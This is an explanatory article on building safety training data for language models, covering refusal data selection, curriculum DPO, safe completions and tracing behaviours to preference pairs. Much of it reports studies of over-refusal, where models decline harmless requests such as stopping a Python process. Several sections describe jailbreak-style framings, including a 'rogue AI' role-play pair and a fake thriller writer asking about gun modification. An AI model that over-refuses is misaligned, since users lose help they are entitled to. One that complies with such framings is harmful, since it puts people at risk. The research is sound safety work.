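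The prompts may explain part of the remaining gap. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues split Aegis prompts into those a model already refused and those it answered unsafely, and paired every prompt with the same one-sentence refusal. Training on the prompts it had answered unsafely made the model safer than training on those it had already refused. Most BeaverTails prompts date from attacks on much weaker assistants in 2022, so current models may already refuse more of them.

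DataRx, the team's selection method, builds on this. It keeps only refusals and scores each one by how much it would add to what the model already does:

score = R(dataset's answer) − R(model's own answer).

R measures whether the model's internal activity when it reads an answer is closer to its average activity on 100 sample refusals or on 100 sample compliant answers. One model gave a chatty answer when asked how to deface Mount Rushmore, with R = −0.100. The refusal in the dataset had R = 0.140. The example's score is the difference, 0.240, which ranked it near the top. A question about robbing the Louvre, which the model already refused to answer, scored −0.024.

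*How I Aligned Your Model* applies a similar principle in DPO. It samples several answers to each prompt from the model and pairs a refusal with an unsafe answer, so a prompt that the model always refuses yields no pair.

### Fewer pairs with a curriculum

The order of the examples can matter too. Kumar and colleagues trained models on preference pairs from easy to hard, a method known as curriculum learning. To judge difficulty, they had the untrained model answer each prompt and calculated

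m = cos(own answer, chosen) − cos(own answer, rejected),

where cos is the similarity between the embeddings of two answers. A high m marks an easy pair, because the model's own answer already resembles the safe one.

Training ran in three stages of increasing difficulty. At step t of the T steps in a stage, the program drew only from the easiest fraction of that stage's pairs,

c(t) = √((1 − c₀²)·t/T + c₀²),

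where c₀ is the fraction available at the start. If c₀ is close to zero, half the pairs are available after a quarter of the steps. After each stage, the trained model replaced DPO's reference model.

Kumar and colleagues trained on PiKacHHU, their filtered set of 10,931 pairs, starting from versions of Llama 3 8B, Qwen 3 8B and Yi 1.5 9B whose built-in refusals other developers had removed. With all the training pairs, the curriculum reduced harmful answers to an average of 9.9% across three test sets, compared with 23.5% for ordinary DPO. With 75% of the training pairs, about 6,600, it matched or beat ordinary DPO trained on the full set for both Llama and Qwen. With 50%, it still did so for Llama but fell behind for Qwen. On the 45,175 pairs built from BeaverTails, half the data was enough.

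This is weaker evidence about data than it may seem. The curriculum was much safer than ordinary DPO when both used all the pairs, so it could lose some of that lead with fewer pairs and still match ordinary DPO. Measuring how much the last quarter of the pairs contributed would require comparing each method's results at 75% and 100%. The results for Qwen were also noisy. On one test, ordinary DPO had a standard deviation of 10 points between training runs.

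### Why a small dataset can be enough

Li and colleagues suggest that pretraining already teaches a model what harmful content looks like. They think safety data has to show the model where the boundary between harmful and harmless requests lies, and that memorising when to refuse and when to comply is not enough. Zhang and colleagues similarly suggest that a few good examples may be enough, because fine-tuning mainly shapes behaviour and does not have to reteach what the model learned in pretraining.

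Bianchi and colleagues found some evidence of this prior knowledge in a model trained without safety data. The model disagreed when asked "Do you think that violence against women is a migrants issue?", but complied when told to write a reason why it was. It could evidently produce the safe view, but nothing in its training had taught it to decline an instruction on the basis of that view.

Xie and colleagues report that ten examples were enough to produce effective refusals in a reasoning model, s1.1, but a new model probably needs more. s1.1 descends from Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, which had already had safety training and scored 82.8% on the same safety tests. Training on reasoning lowered that score to 38.3%, so the ten examples may have restored refusals the model had already learned. The same caveat applies to *DataRx*, where all three models had already been trained as assistants. The WildJailbreak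 and Qwen 3.5 experiments are a better guide for anyone starting from scratch because they began with base models, and they used thousands of examples.

### Where small datasets fall short

Models do not recognise harm in every form. The WildJailbreak results show that learning to refuse direct requests does not protect a model against disguised ones, and much smaller changes in wording can matter too. Bianchi and colleagues trained some models on questions ("How do I break into a house?") and others on the same requests written as instructions ("Write a step-by-step guide to breaking into a house"). The models trained only on questions complied with harmful instructions more often.

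Format has a similar effect. *When Style Breaks Safety* (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 10,000 instructions that asked for lists or poems, along with 50 safety examples. Only safety examples in the same style as the rest of the data fully preserved the model's refusals in both cases. The effect was more noticeable with poems than with lists.

The benefit of Aegis also depended on the task. For Mistral 7B, it cut unsafe answers from 90% to 28% for school mathematics, but only from 82% to 81% for code and from 68% to 67% for English-to-Chinese translation. One possible reason is that programs and translated paragraphs are long, so a hundred short refusals make up a tiny share of the training tokens.

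There is less evidence about languages other than English. *How I Aligned Your Model* uses templates to extend safety training to many languages, which would be unnecessary if the effect of a few hundred English examples transferred fully. Most public safety data is in English, so the dataset sizes in these experiments give little guidance on how many examples another language needs.

Small datasets also tend to miss rare harms. Kumar and colleagues sorted their prompts by type of harm. The rare types, each with less than 5% of the training prompts, together made up 39% of the test prompts. After ordinary DPO, the models gave harmful answers to 29.7% of the test prompts on rare types and 16.5% of those on common types. The curriculum reduced these rates to 7.5% and 4.4%. For malware and cyberattacks, which made up only 2.1% of the training prompts, the rate fell from 24.2% to 3.8%.

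Careful selection can improve coverage without adding examples. Li and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks down a model's internal activity into features, many of which correspond to recognisable topics such as biological weapons. They identified features that were more common in safety data than in ordinary instructions, then chose prompts that covered as many of these features as possible per word. A model trained on 1,200 prompts chosen this way from TRIDENT-Core gave unsafe answers to 8.9% of test prompts on average, compared with 13.1% for a model trained on 1,200 random ones.

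## Why does safety data make models refuse harmless requests?

"How can I kill a Python process?" is a routine question about stopping a program, but a model fine-tuned to refuse questions about killing people may refuse it too. Fine-tuning changes weights that the model uses for many prompts, so training it to refuse a harmful request also affects its responses to harmless requests that look similar. The size of the effect depends on how the refusals are worded and what else the dataset contains.

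### How a refusal spreads to other prompts

Suppose a dataset pairs "How can I kill my neighbour's python?" with "Sorry, I can't help with that." Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) makes "Sorry" a more likely first token by adjusting the weights that most affect the model's output for this prompt. The harmless question "How can I kill a Python process?" has similar words in a similar order, so its answer probably depends on many of the same weights. The model therefore becomes more likely to open with "Sorry" there too, even though that question was not in the training data.

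Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, describe this with a formula from the study of learning dynamics, which examines how training on one example changes a model's predictions on another. When a model takes a small training step on prompt x, its scores for the possible first tokens of its answer to another prompt, x′, change by roughly

learning rate × K(x′, x) × error on x.

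The error is the gap between the model's prediction for x and the answer in the training data. K measures how similar the two prompts are to the model. To calculate it, one works out how much each token's score would change if each weight changed slightly, for x and for x′, then multiplies the two sets of sensitivities weight by weight and adds up the products. K is large when the same weights matter for both prompts. Lu and colleagues reduce K to one number, its overall size, and divide this by the size of K for x′ paired with itself. They consider only the first token because it largely determines whether the answer will be a refusal.

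Suppose, as an invented example, that training adds 10 to the log-odds (the logarithm of the odds) of refusing harmful prompts, and that the Python question gets 60% of that increase while a question about hurricanes gets 10%. If the model had a 1% chance of refusing each question before training, it would then refuse the Python question 80% of the time and the hurricane question 3% of the time. Ordinary instructions in the training mixture push these probabilities back down.

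Lu and colleagues fine-tuned three base models on 20,000 general instructions and 1,000 harmful prompts from HH-RLHF, which they paired with refusals written by GPT-4o. As the models learned to refuse more harmful prompts, they also refused more harmless prompts that looked harmful, eventually over 20% of them. For part of the training, the smallest model had about a 10% probability of refusing even ordinary prompts like "Describe what happens when a hurricane forms".

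The team then measured the similarity, K, between 25 harmful prompts from XSTest, 25 harmless prompts from the same test, and 25 ordinary instructions. K between the harmful prompts and their harmless lookalikes was high and hardly changed during training. The model was evidently learning to refuse during SFT without learning to tell the two groups apart.

These measurements do not prove that similarity causes over-refusal. XSTest's harmful prompts are small edits of its harmless ones, so the two sets are unusually similar. The size of K measures how strongly one prompt affects another, but not whether the effect makes refusal more likely. The lookalikes were also more similar to ordinary instructions than ordinary instructions were to each other, so K may partly reflect something other than meaning, such as XSTest's short question format.

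Lu and colleagues provided stronger evidence by changing the similarity directly. Before safety training, they added a stage that trained roughly the lower half of each model to represent 250 harmless XSTest prompts differently from 500 harmful prompts. This stage contained no refusals, and the safety training that followed was unchanged.

The table compares this with ordinary safety training and with a version that added XSTest's harmless prompts to the SFT data. The first number in each cell is the percentage of harmless OR-Bench prompts that the model refused. OR-Bench is an over-refusal test that was not used to train any of the models. The second number is the percentage of answers to harmful prompts that Llama Guard labelled unsafe.

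| Model | Ordinary safety training | XSTest prompts added to SFT | Separation stage first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 28 / 28 | 31 / 23 | 17 / 19 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 66 / 5 | 47 / 5 | 29 / 6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 41 / 7 | 41 / 9 | 15 / 9 |

Separating the prompts beforehand cut over-refusal by more than half in the two larger models and made them only slightly less safe. But Llama's accuracy on OpenBookQA, a science test, fell from 45% to 39%, and a judge model preferred the two larger models' answers to those of versions with ordinary safety training only 46% of the time.

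### Harmless wording in harmful prompts

Most of the words in a harmful prompt are harmless. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite each harmful training prompt to remove the harm and keep everything else. For example, a request for steps to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became a request for steps to access the cabinet and retrieve the documents legally. Xue and colleagues call these harmless remainders "refusal triggers".

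A version of Llama 3 8B with its safety training removed refused 3.6% of the triggers. After SFT on only the harmful prompts, it refused all the triggers. When ordinary instructions carried 80% of the loss weight, it still refused 71%. It refused only 45% of looser rewrites that dropped details such as the cabinet, as expected if refusals spread by similarity.

The word "kill" could become a trigger like this. So could the phrase "How can I", which appears in many harmful questions, and the names of social groups, which are common in hateful prompts.

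### Refuse without Refusal

The answers in a safety dataset matter as well as the prompts. A typical refusal is a stock statement ("I'm sorry, but I cannot assist you with that request") followed by a reason ("Counterfeiting money is illegal and can result in serious consequences"). *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) tested which part causes over-refusal.

In one experiment, Llama 3.3 70B rewrote the answers in 256 examples from the dataset by Bianchi and colleagues in three versions: statement only, reason only, and statement followed by reason. Four base models were then fine-tuned on each version, along with 1,024 general instructions. Over-refusal was measured on the harmless prompts from XSTest and on OKTest, which contains 300 similar questions. A judge model labelled the answers and counted partial refusals as refusals. Its labels agreed well with human ones (kappa 0.81).

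The table gives the percentage of harmless prompts refused after training on 256 safety examples, then after training on 2,048.

| Base model | Statement only | Statement and reason | Reason only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54 → 82 | 60 → 66 | 35 → 34 |
| Mistral 7B | 45 → 57 | 48 → 52 | 24 → 34 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 46 → 61 | 52 → 57 | 32 → 41 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 58 → 81 | 53 → 63 | 29 → 44 |

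Models trained only on reasons refused the fewest harmless prompts at both sizes, and at 512 and 1,024 examples. The advantage held for models with 2 billion to 72 billion parameters. It also held when Kim and Kim cut each reason to one sentence, so answer length doesn't explain it. Adding data made over-refusal much worse in models trained on statements alone, especially Llama and Qwen.

Training on reasons alone increased compliance with harmful requests, but usually only slightly. With 256 examples, models trained this way complied with 3% to 6% of the prompts in MaliciousInstruct, a set of plainly harmful requests, compared with 0% to 3% for models trained on both statements and reasons. The gap was widest at 512 examples, where Mistral complied with 12% after training on reasons alone and 3% after training on both. On AdvBench, another set of direct requests, no model trained on reasons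 alone complied with more than 4%. Across four tests that included jailbreaks, the average compliance rates of the two kinds of model differed by no more than about one percentage point.

General ability changed little in most cases, although Qwen's score on school mathematics was 69% with reasons alone and 76% with both parts.

### Why the stock apology matters

A fixed opening gives the model an easy pattern to learn, because the same few words are correct for every harmful prompt. Kim and Kim measured first-token entropy, which is low when a model is nearly certain how to begin. On XSTest's harmless prompts, Llama's entropy was 0.25 after training on refusal statements and reasons, and 0.84 after training on reasons alone. They also examined which words most influenced the first token in 79 of these prompts. An isolated risky word had the most influence in 48 cases after training on statements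 and reasons, and in none after training on reasons alone.

An opening phrase can increase over-refusal even when it isn't a refusal. When Kim and Kim put "Thank you for asking!" before every reason, Llama refused 55% of the harmless prompts, compared with 35% without the phrase. Because the phrase appeared only in the safety examples, Llama may have learned to follow it with a warning. Using 15 different refusal statements instead of one reduced Llama's over-refusal from 60% to 45% but made no difference for Gemma.

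In another experiment, Kim and Kim trained models on reasons but added a refusal statement when the prompt contained a chosen word. With "kill" as the word, Mistral's compliance with harmless "kill" questions fell from 86% to 70%, and Llama's fell from 82% to 76%. There were only 50 test questions per word, so Llama's drop amounts to three questions. The effect also spread beyond the chosen word, since Llama answered fewer harmless questions about money whichever word was chosen.

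Kim and Kim asked a model about killing a Python process, using example answers in the prompt instead of fine-tuning. The model apologised and said it could not help when the examples contained refusal statements, but it explained how to use the "kill" command when they contained only reasons.

Reasons also worked better when they named the requested action than when they referred generically to "this kind of behavior". Llama refused 25% of harmless prompts after training on specific reasons and 37% after training on generic ones. A developer could make this change by rewriting the answers in an existing dataset, without collecting new prompts.

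### Benign contrast prompts

Other remedies add harmless prompts to the training data. If refusals spread to similar prompts, helpful answers should too. A contrast prompt resembles the harmful prompts more closely than a general instruction does, so adding the Python question with a correct answer should prevent more refusals of other harmless "kill" questions than adding a recipe would.

WildJailbreak has the largest public collection of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. It includes about 50,000 direct questions, such as how to eliminate bacteria when preparing raw sushi, and about 79,000 jailbreak-style prompts. In the earlier comparison, a model trained without either kind refused more than half of harmless jailbreak-style prompts.

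The effect on direct questions in *WildTeaming at Scale* was much smaller. On XSTest, the model refused 8.4% of harmless prompts when trained without safety data, 10.4% when only direct harmful requests were added, and 6.4% when both harmful and harmless direct requests were added. The 300,000 general instructions in the mixture may already have limited over-refusal of direct questions, but they contained few prompts that looked like jailbreaks.

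Xue and colleagues tested how close the contrast prompts need to be. They replaced about 22,000 ordinary instructions with 248 harmless prompts based on their refusal triggers. The table gives the results for the Llama model.

| Harmless training data | School maths problems refused | Hard OR-Bench prompts refused | Harmful requests fulfilled (SORRY-Bench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 0% | 16.8% | 85.7% |
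| 22,000 ordinary instructions | 95.8% | 99.9% | 1.4% |
| 248 matched prompts | 1.0% | 59.2% | 8.0% |

The matched prompts worked far better, but the comparison may exaggerate their advantage. Bianchi and colleagues and Lu and colleagues also mixed refusals with ordinary instructions, and their models remained far more usable. The training in this comparison probably weighted the refusals unusually heavily. Even with the matched prompts, the model refused more than half of the hard OR-Bench prompts.

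### FalseReject and CoCoNot

FalseReject, a 2025 dataset, pairs harmless questions that sound alarming with answers that reason about the context before helping. For the Python question, such an answer might explain that "kill" means ending a program and then give the command.

The middle column of the table from Lu and colleagues shows the effect of a simpler version of this approach, which added XSTest's harmless prompts to the SFT data. This reduced over-refusal on OR-Bench for only one of the three models, Qwen 2.5 7B. All three still refused 16% to 26% of XSTest's harmless prompts, even after training on them. These 250 prompts made up only about 1% of the SFT data, whereas harmless WildJailbreak prompts made up 20% of the mixture in *WildTeaming at Scale*. Contrast prompts may have little effect if they are a tiny share of the training data.

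CoCoNot's categories of request need different replies. For example, a model should admit that it doesn't know the answer to a question nobody can answer, while it may need to refuse a dangerous request. A dataset that gives every such prompt the same apology would not show this difference.

CoCoNot's contrast set of harmless requests is a fairly easy test. After ordinary safety training, the three models in Lu and colleagues' study refused 6% to 13% of its 379 prompts, compared with 28% to 66% on OR-Bench. The contrast set's value as training data is harder to judge from Ai2's models, because Ai2 trained them on CoCoNot together with WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak.

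### Drawing a boundary within one topic

Some developers want a model to answer certain requests about a subject and refuse others. A model that tutors students in civics might have to explain how an election works but refuse to write targeted propaganda about it. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) tried to teach Qwen 3 8B this distinction.

The model was first trained on about 40,000 manipulative political requests, paired with refusals. Its refusal rate on new requests of this kind rose from 9% to 85%. Although the training prompts were all political, its average rate of unsafe answers on three general safety tests fell from 26.3% to 0.1%. But it also refused 74% of XSTest's harmless prompts, up from 2%, which tests using only harmful prompts would have missed.

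The team took manipulative requests from the training data and had a model write a harmless request on the same subject as each one, to mark the boundary between the two kinds. They added 4,986 of these harmless requests to a slightly smaller set of refusals. The test used 1,539 new pairs.

| Held-out political prompts | Refusals only | With harmless counterparts |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless prompts refused | 32.9% | 4.2% |
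| Harmful prompts refused | 91.9% | 87.7% |

The model wrongly refused about 443 fewer harmless prompts and failed to refuse about 64 more harmful ones. Whether this is a good trade-off depends on how often users make each kind of request and how much damage the harmful answers could do.

The same kind of generator produced the counterparts in the training data and the test, so the model may have learned some of the generator's habits along with the political distinction. The main results also cover only one topic and one model. Still, the experiment measures the model's behaviour on both sides of the boundary with closely matched prompts, which a general refusal rate cannot do.

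The source of the helpful answers also mattered. When general prompts from SafeChain were added with their original answers, the model refused 15.2% of XSTest's harmless prompts. When Qwen wrote its own answers to almost the same prompts and a classifier checked them, the rate fell to 5.2%, with a modest increase in unsafe answers. A model may stay helpful more easily when it is trained on answers in its own style than on answers in another style.

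### From refusals to safe completions

All of these remedies still require the model to decide whether a request deserves an answer. In 2025 OpenAI instead trained GPT-5 with a method that judges whether the answer is safe, described in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025).

OpenAI's earlier model, o3, responded differently to two requests for the same technical details about igniting fireworks from a distance. It gave full instructions when the request read like an engineering exercise, but refused when the wording sounded slightly more suspicious. Such requests are called dual-use because the same information can be used for legitimate or harmful purposes.

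The new training begins with SFT on examples of three kinds of answer:

- a direct answer, when the request is harmless
- a safe completion, which gives general guidance but leaves out dangerous details
- a refusal with a brief explanation and safe alternatives

Reinforcement learning then gives each answer the reward

r = h · s,

where h is its helpfulness and s its safety, both between 0 and 1. With some invented scores, complete instructions for a dangerous device might have h = 0.9 and s = 0, and so earn nothing. A bare apology with h = 0.1 and s = 1 would earn 0.1, and useful general advice with h = 0.6 and s = 1 would earn 0.6. For the Python question, the full answer is completely safe, so an apology would throw away most of the available reward.

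Yuan and colleagues compared this method with refusal training on two otherwise similar models. Human reviewers rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained model. The reviewers found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's in 30%, with the rest tied. They did not see OpenAI's safety policy, so these results do not depend on its definition of safety.

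In OpenAI's automatic scoring, helpfulness rose most on malicious requests, by more than one point on a four-point scale, partly because the scale gives a flat refusal the lowest score. Safety improved on dual-use requests overall but got slightly worse on malicious requests for help with illegal acts.

The new models' unsafe answers tended to be less dangerous. On prompts about biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers posed a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. The two models differ in many other ways, so the training method may not explain the whole difference. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, a shorter account for the public, attributes the milder failures to the model's greater caution when it complies.

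### What this means for datasets of refusals

A dataset that pairs harmful prompts with apologies can teach a model only to refuse, and usually to refuse poorly. It contains no examples of helping with the safe part of a request, so a model trained on it alone will either comply fully or refuse.

Developers can keep the prompts but would need to rewrite many of the answers. A person or model would have to decide what can safely be said about each request, which requires a more detailed policy than labelling requests "harmful" or "safe". OpenAI revised its policy on illegal activity for this reason. The old policy told the model to refuse requests for advice on wrongdoing. Now the model may, for example, give a broad overview of how car thieves work, provided that the answer would not make stealing a car materially easier. A refusal that was correct under the old policy could therefore be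 an error under the new one.

Preference data would also need to change, because a pair with a refusal and a dangerous answer does not show that a careful partial answer is better than both. Some newer datasets, such as NVIDIA's data for Nemotron 3 Super, already include answers that help with the harmless part of a request.

### Is the trade-off inherent?

If a model estimates how harmful a request is and refuses above some threshold, lowering the threshold makes it refuse more harmful requests but also more harmless ones. Better data can improve the estimate, so that the model answers fewer harmful requests and refuses fewer harmless ones.

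Much of the over-refusal in these experiments comes from the data. After training on 256 of Bianchi and colleagues' examples with statements and reasons, Llama 3.1 8B refused 60% of harmless prompts and complied with 2% of harmful ones. Meta's assistant, built on the same base model, refused only 17% of the harmless prompts and complied with 4% to 7% of the harmful ones in the tests by Kim and Kim. Meta used far more data and other training methods, but its result shows that the base model could tell harmless prompts from harmful ones much better than it did after training on the small dataset.

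ThinkSafe, a method that trains a model on its own filtered answers, apparently made Qwen 3 8B much safer without increasing over-refusal. López-Ávila and colleagues cite results in which it reduced the model's average rate of unsafe answers on three tests from about 26% to 5.6%, and the trained model refused only 1.2% of XSTest's harmless prompts. In their own test, the original model had refused 2%.

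Evidence is mixed on whether models internally distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites an earlier finding by Zheng and colleagues that chat models largely separate the two in their internal activity. This suggests that models often refuse harmless requests despite having the information to avoid doing so. However, Lu and colleagues found that classifiers using the internal features of recent models were still not accurate enough to rely on. Even if a model represents two prompts differently, it can use many of the same weights to answer both, so training it to refuse one could also make it refuse the other.

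In practice, some trade-off has remained between answering harmless requests and refusing similar harmful ones. When Xue and colleagues made their contrast prompts less similar to the harmful ones, refusals of ordinary requests rose from 21% to 55%, while harmful compliance fell from 8.0% to 3.5%. They consider this trade-off inherent. However, they varied only one part of one training recipe, so their experiment doesn't rule out that other data would do better on both measures.

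The case for an inherent trade-off is strongest for dual-use requests. A fireworks technician and someone building a bomb could type the same question, and no label on that question would be right for both. Safe completions lessen this problem but do not remove it. In OpenAI's example, GPT-5 withheld the electrical figures and offered a checklist of questions for the supplier, so a legitimate technician would still have to get the figures elsewhere.

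## Can a behaviour be traced to particular examples?

Developers often notice a change in a model and then have to find the training examples that caused it. If preference training makes a model more willing to help with harmful requests, any of the preference pairs could be the cause. The part of Dolci that Ai2 used for Olmo 3 Instruct's DPO stage has 259,922 pairs. Reading them at one minute each would take one person about two years of full-time work.

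Someone who reads preference data might still not know what it teaches. Two answers to the same prompt usually differ in length, formatting and tone as well as in whether they help, and DPO reinforces any difference that regularly separates "chosen" answers from "rejected" ones. Pairs can also teach opposite behaviours. In Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri describe pairs in OLMo 2's preference data where the "chosen" answer helped with a harmful request and the "rejected" one refused, and other pairs where the reverse was true. Reading samples of each kind would not show which behaviour the model would learn.

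Tracing a behaviour takes experiments. According to Ai2 (2026), these require the individual preference pairs, checkpoints (saved copies of the model) from before and after each training stage, and a training recipe that others can rerun. With only a finished model, researchers cannot tell whether a behaviour came from pretraining, SFT or DPO. Most of this work uses Ai2's models and data because Ai2 releases the pairs, checkpoints and recipe.

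### Estimating influence without retraining

The direct way to measure one example's effect is to train the model again without it, but doing this for each of 100,000 examples would take 100,000 training runs. Influence functions estimate the answer from a single trained model. The influence of a training example on a test answer is

I = −g_testᵀ · H⁻¹ · g_train.

Each g is a gradient, which lists how much the loss on that example would change if each weight increased slightly. H, the Hessian, describes how the gradients change as the weights move. Suppose a model has only two weights, with gradients of (1, −2) for the test answer and (0.5, −1) for the training example. If we ignore H, I = −(0.5 + 2) = −2.5. The negative sign means that giving the training example more weight would lower the loss on the test answer, so the model would become more likely to give that answer.

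For a model with 6.9 billion weights, H would have almost 50 quintillion entries. Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2025), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, used an approximation called DataInf, which needs only the gradients. They trained four models of 1.4 to 7 billion parameters on about 100,000 pairs from HH-RLHF, covering both helpfulness and harmlessness. Each model went through SFT on the "chosen" answers, then either DPO or reinforcement learning with a reward model. On average:

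- The share of stereotyped statements that the models agreed with rose from below 40% to above 80%.
- Accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell by a quarter.
- Leaks of information that the user had asked the model to keep private rose by 12%.
- The models failed to recognise 38% to 40% of immoral acts as wrong, down from 57%.
- Toxicity hardly changed.

Supervised fine-tuning caused most of the change in stereotyping and truthfulness. Li and colleagues suspect that the helpfulness data taught the models to agree with users.

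They then estimated which pairs had caused these changes. For each test prompt, they calculated how strongly each training pair pushed the model from its answer before a training stage towards its answer afterwards. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average scores were small, from about −0.02 to 0.15, but a few pairs can have a lot of influence even when the average is low.

The scores mostly agreed with human judgement on a handful of pairs, but Li and colleagues had picked those pairs because they looked harmful. In one, a user asks how to steal an identity and the "chosen" answer recommends malware. The researchers did not retrain the model without the highest-scoring pairs, so the scores remain estimates. The calculation also describes small changes to the finished model, and they had to assume that pairs with influence at the end of training had influence throughout.

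Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, checked influence functions by retraining small models on controlled selections of pretraining text. High-scoring examples were relevant on average but did not always have the property under study, so someone reading a list of the most influential examples may not recognise why they matter.

### Removing examples and training again

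Xiao and Aranguri used retraining to study a fault that appeared in OLMo 2 7B during DPO. Before DPO, the model refused requests such as one to write false rumours about a competitor in no more than 50 words. Afterwards, it often complied if the request included an instruction about length or format, but both versions refused without such an instruction.

To find the cause, they collected 150 prompts on which the two versions differed. They ran both versions' answers through the model from before DPO, averaged its internal activity over each answer, and subtracted one average from the other. They averaged these differences across the prompts to get a "probe", a direction in the model's internal activity that represents the change in behaviour. They then calculated the same difference for the "chosen" and "rejected" answers in each of 378,000 training pairs, and ranked the pairs by how closely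 their differences matched the probe.

Removing the top 30,000 pairs and repeating DPO reduced harmful answers by 63% on 120 prompts based on real users' requests. Scores for mathematics, instruction following and over-refusal did not get worse. Swapping the labels on the same pairs, so that the refusals became the "chosen" answers, reduced harmful answers by 78% but slightly lowered the mathematics score. Twenty language models had written the answers in the dataset, and leaving out the data from the worst four reduced harmful answers by 84%.

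The probe worked better than a judge model or a gradient-based influence method when each chose 30,000 pairs to remove, but worse than both at the smallest number of removals. Ranking the whole dataset cost about $30 with the probe, $320 with gradients and $500 with the judge.

This is stronger evidence of cause than an influence score, because the compared models started from the same checkpoint and differed in their preference data. Xiao and Aranguri also removed pairs at random to check that the effect did not come just from having less data. The experiment shows only that the 30,000 pairs, 8% of the dataset, mattered as a group, and any one of them might have had no effect.

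The top-ranked pairs were also an unlikely source of the fault. The five highest contained requests for crude comedy, explicit stories or mockery involving celebrities and fictional characters, and none was about misleading a competitor's customers. In each, the "chosen" answer complied and the "rejected" one declined, so the model may have learned from such pairs that it should comply with detailed writing instructions.

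### Predicting the effect before training

Someone must notice a fault before this kind of probe can be used. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) tried to predict what DPO would teach before running it. They also work at Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models and sells tools based on that research. Their main test used Llama 3.1 8B, which they had fine-tuned on Dolci's SFT data.

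The method uses the features that a sparse autoencoder finds in the model's internal activity:

1. Run every pair through the model and record which features are active in the "chosen" and "rejected" answers.
2. Group features that tend to occur together into concepts, such as refusal or religious practice.
3. Group pairs whose answers involve similar concepts, ignoring which answer they appear in. Otherwise the grouping would already contain the result that the next step is meant to test.
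4. Score each pair on each concept. A feature counts as +1 if it is active only in the "chosen" answer, −1 if only in the "rejected" one, and 0 otherwise, and the score is the average over the concept's features.
5. Subtract the average score of all other pairs from the average within the group, and keep the result only if its sign is the same in both halves of the data.

Suppose refusal has ten features. If six are active only in the "rejected" answer and one only in the "chosen" answer, the pair scores (1 − 6)/10 = −0.5. If the group averages −0.3 and the rest of the data averages +0.1, the difference is −0.4, so the labels in this group discourage refusal more than the labels in the rest of the data. Subtracting the average for the rest of the data matters because "chosen" answers may be longer throughout the dataset, which would activate more features of every kind.

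Bhalla and colleagues then ran DPO and measured how the concepts in the model's answers changed. The predictions explained 90% of the variation between concepts (R² = 0.9). When they looked for changes on particular kinds of prompt, the predictions explained 58% of the variation. Both tests used prompts from Dolci, so they do not show how well the method predicts behaviour on unfamiliar prompts.

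One prediction was that DPO would make the model less safe. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, a shorter account of the work, gives an example of the preference pairs behind this prediction. The user invents a world without ethics, casts the model as a rogue AI and asks it to find a drug dealer. The "chosen" answer goes along with the request, while the "rejected" one refuses. After DPO, the model tried to help a user who claimed to be a thriller writer with details of an illegal gun modification, which it had refused to give before.

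### Restoring the lost safety

Bhalla and colleagues tested several remedies on four models, two of them from the Olmo 3 family. They first measured a "refusal direction" in each model, which is the average difference in its internal activity between harmful and harmless prompts. They used this direction to give every answer a refusal score.

The simplest remedy was to remove the 5% of pairs in which the "rejected" answer's score exceeded the "chosen" answer's by the most. That is about 13,000 pairs in Dolci. Another remedy, reward shaping, keeps all the pairs but changes the DPO loss to

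loss = −log σ(β·Δ + λ·(s_chosen − s_rejected)),

with a negative λ. Take λ = −2 and a pair whose "chosen" answer scores one point lower for refusal. The added term is +2, so at the start of training the pair's weight is σ(−2) = 0.12 instead of the usual 0.5. If the "chosen" answer scores one point higher, the weight is 0.88. Training then learns less from pairs that favour compliance and more from pairs that favour refusal.

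In the table, the first number in each cell is the average percentage of harmful answers on the safety tests. The second is the percentage of harmless WildJailbreak prompts that the model refused.

| Model | Before DPO | Ordinary DPO | 5% of pairs removed | Reward shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.7 / 11.2 | 21.7 / 1.2 | 15.6 / 4.0 | 4.0 / 15.6 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 12.0 / 10.4 | 13.2 / 2.0 | 5.8 / 6.8 | 1.4 / 19.6 |
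| Olmo 3.1 32B | 9.0 / 10.0 | 14.3 / 0.0 | 5.1 / 2.4 | 3.4 / 3.6 |
| Tülu 3 70B | 7.4 / 11.6 | 19.7 / 2.4 | 5.0 / 6.0 | 0.3 / 14.4 |

Ordinary DPO made all four models more harmful, although only slightly in the case of Olmo 3 7B. It also raised their average accuracy on 17 reasoning tests by 3 to 12 percentage points and nearly eliminated refusals of harmless prompts. Removing 5% of the pairs restored all the lost safety and made three models much safer than they had been before DPO. Accuracy stayed within about a percentage point of its level after ordinary DPO. The models refused 2 to 5 percentage points more of the harmless prompts than after ordinary DPO, but still fewer than before it. Reward shaping made the models safer still, but three of them then refused more harmless prompts than they had before DPO.

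These results probably overstate how well the remedies work a little, because the team tried several settings on the smaller models and reported the best. The table also doesn't compare the remedies with removing 5% of pairs at random. The team chose the pairs by their refusal scores, not by the groups the prediction method had found. The experiment is therefore good evidence that pairs rewarding compliance over refusal made the models less safe, but it doesn't show how much of the effect came from fictional scenarios like the rogue AI.

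### A behaviour that survived removal

The prediction method also found a behaviour that few people would think to test for. Dolci contains requests for fan fiction in which characters relax in a pond and pass gas, and the smell kills the fish. The "chosen" answers write the scene in detail, while the "rejected" ones politely decline. After DPO, the model wrote such stories with more of the genre's typical elements, and its average score on a scale measuring them rose from 3.26 to 3.87.

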